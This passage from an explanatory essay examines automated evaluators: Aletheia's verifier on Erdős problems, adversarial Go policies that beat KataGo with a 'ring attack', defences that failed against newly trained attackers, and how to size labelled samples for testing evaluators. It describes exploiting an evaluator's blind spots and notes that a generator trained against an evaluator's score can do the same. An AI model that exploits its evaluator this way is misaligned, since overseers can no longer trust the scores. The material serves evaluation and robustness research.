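The other 137 gradable answers had fundamental flaws, so the verifier's precision was 31.5% by the looser standard and 6.5% by the stricter one. Of the 13 answers that met the stricter standard, five seemed to be new solutions to all or part of a problem, three repeated solutions that people later found in the literature, and five pointed to published solutions. The researchers didn't think any of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news article about Aletheia, reports four new solutions instead of five.

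Low precision doesn't by itself show that the verifier did worse here than on ordinary maths. The evaluator in the running example accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its precision would also be about 32% if only 5% of answers were right. But it would then accept only 14% of all answers, whereas Aletheia's verifier passed 30%. Counting one answer per problem, Aletheia's verifier passed at least 22% of wrong answers (137 of 625), even if every answer it rejected was wrong. Nobody graded the rejected answers, so the exact rate is unknown.

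The verifier was still useful as a filter. The team couldn't have checked 700 answers, and the verifier cut that number by 70%. Models have become much better at maths since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

Fifty answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Aletheia often misread technical terms because it lacked the website's definitions, and some problems had lost a condition in copying. In one case, the website's copy was accurate but Erdős's own wording was flawed. A formal proof checker would also have accepted a proof of the flawed statement. The experts spent longer working out what problems meant and whether someone had already solved them than checking the proofs. As they looked further, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

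Other AI results on Erdős problems have gone through different checks, from authors' own reports to formal proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating them as comparable trials.

### Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

Aletheia's verifier faced hard problems, but nobody had chosen them to fool it. The Go program KataGo has played opponents trained to fool it. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo uses a tree search guided by a neural network's estimates, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

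Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

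The opponent is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. But one of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The opponent examined 600 positions per move throughout.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
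| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a move takes over an hour even on a fast home computer. The last two win rates come from too few games to be sure they differ. Search gives limited protection because it uses the same faulty estimates to decide which moves to explore, and it may not look far enough ahead to see the ring captured.

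### How the defences fared

An earlier opponent beat KataGo by tricking it into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, that opponent lost all 1,000 test games. The ring attack was harder to stop. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original ring-attack opponent soon almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

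Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of that defence and two others. The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions per move.

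| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these opponents won by variations on the ring attack. The differences between the variations hardly matter to a human player, but the programs didn't learn a general rule that covered them. The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

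### Why ordinary games hid the fault

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and nothing leads a copy of KataGo to set up the positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's estimates for those positions therefore had little effect on who won, and training didn't correct them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before.

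Suppose a fatal position comes up in one ordinary game in 100,000. A test of 1,000 games would miss it 99% of the time, and the program's win rate would look perfect. An opponent who can steer towards that position can make it come up in almost every game. The win rate in ordinary games is still a good guide to future ordinary games, but it puts no upper bound on how often such an opponent will win.

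Evaluators of language models may be harder to attack in some settings, because a company can keep its evaluator private and update it, whereas the Go opponents trained for a long time against a fixed copy of their target. Secrecy isn't complete protection, though. The original opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong Go programs that it had never trained against. Human players have since used the ring attack to beat several other Go programs.

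Training a generator against an evaluator's score can have the same effect as an attack, because the generator gets repeated feedback on what the evaluator accepts.

### When a small labelled sample is enough

Good results with one generator in one subject are weak evidence that an evaluator will work elsewhere. A better test is to keep the evaluator unchanged and compare it again with random choice and majority voting on new, independently labelled answers.

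A small sample can be enough to check an evaluator after a routine change of generator. With about 100 wrong answers from each generator, there is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if false acceptance rises from 10% to 25%. The wrong answers should come from different questions, because answers to the same question often share a mistake. A generator needs about 140 attempts to produce 100 wrong answers if it is right 30% of the time, and about 1,000 if it is right 90% of the time.

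A developer who cares only about the final output can label submitted answers instead. If about 79% are correct, labelling 250 answers is enough to estimate the success rate to within five percentage points. Resetting a threshold so that 90% of correct answers pass requires about 140 labelled correct answers for similar precision.

A sample of this size can show whether the evaluator works in a new subject, but it may not be enough to repair it, as the 40 labelled solutions per field in *LSR-Ben* illustrate. Labelling may also be the most laborious step. On the Erdős problems, grading about 200 answers took a team of mathematicians, and some of their first judgements about which results were new turned out to be wrong.

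Random samples of ordinary use are least useful for predicting how an evaluator will perform against an opponent who hasn't attacked yet, because they may contain almost none of the damaging cases. Success against old attacks is also a poor predictor. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games but still lost to a new one. It is more informative to give a new attacker access to the current evaluator, then report whether the attacker found a reliable attack and how much computing it used.

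Once someone has trained an attack, a small sample is enough again, because the attack makes the rare fault common. Fifty games were enough to show that KataGo usually lost to an attack even when it examined 10 million positions per move. For the same reason, a developer who has trained a generator against an evaluator should draw the labelled sample after the training, when any mistakes the generator has learned to exploit will be frequent in its answers.
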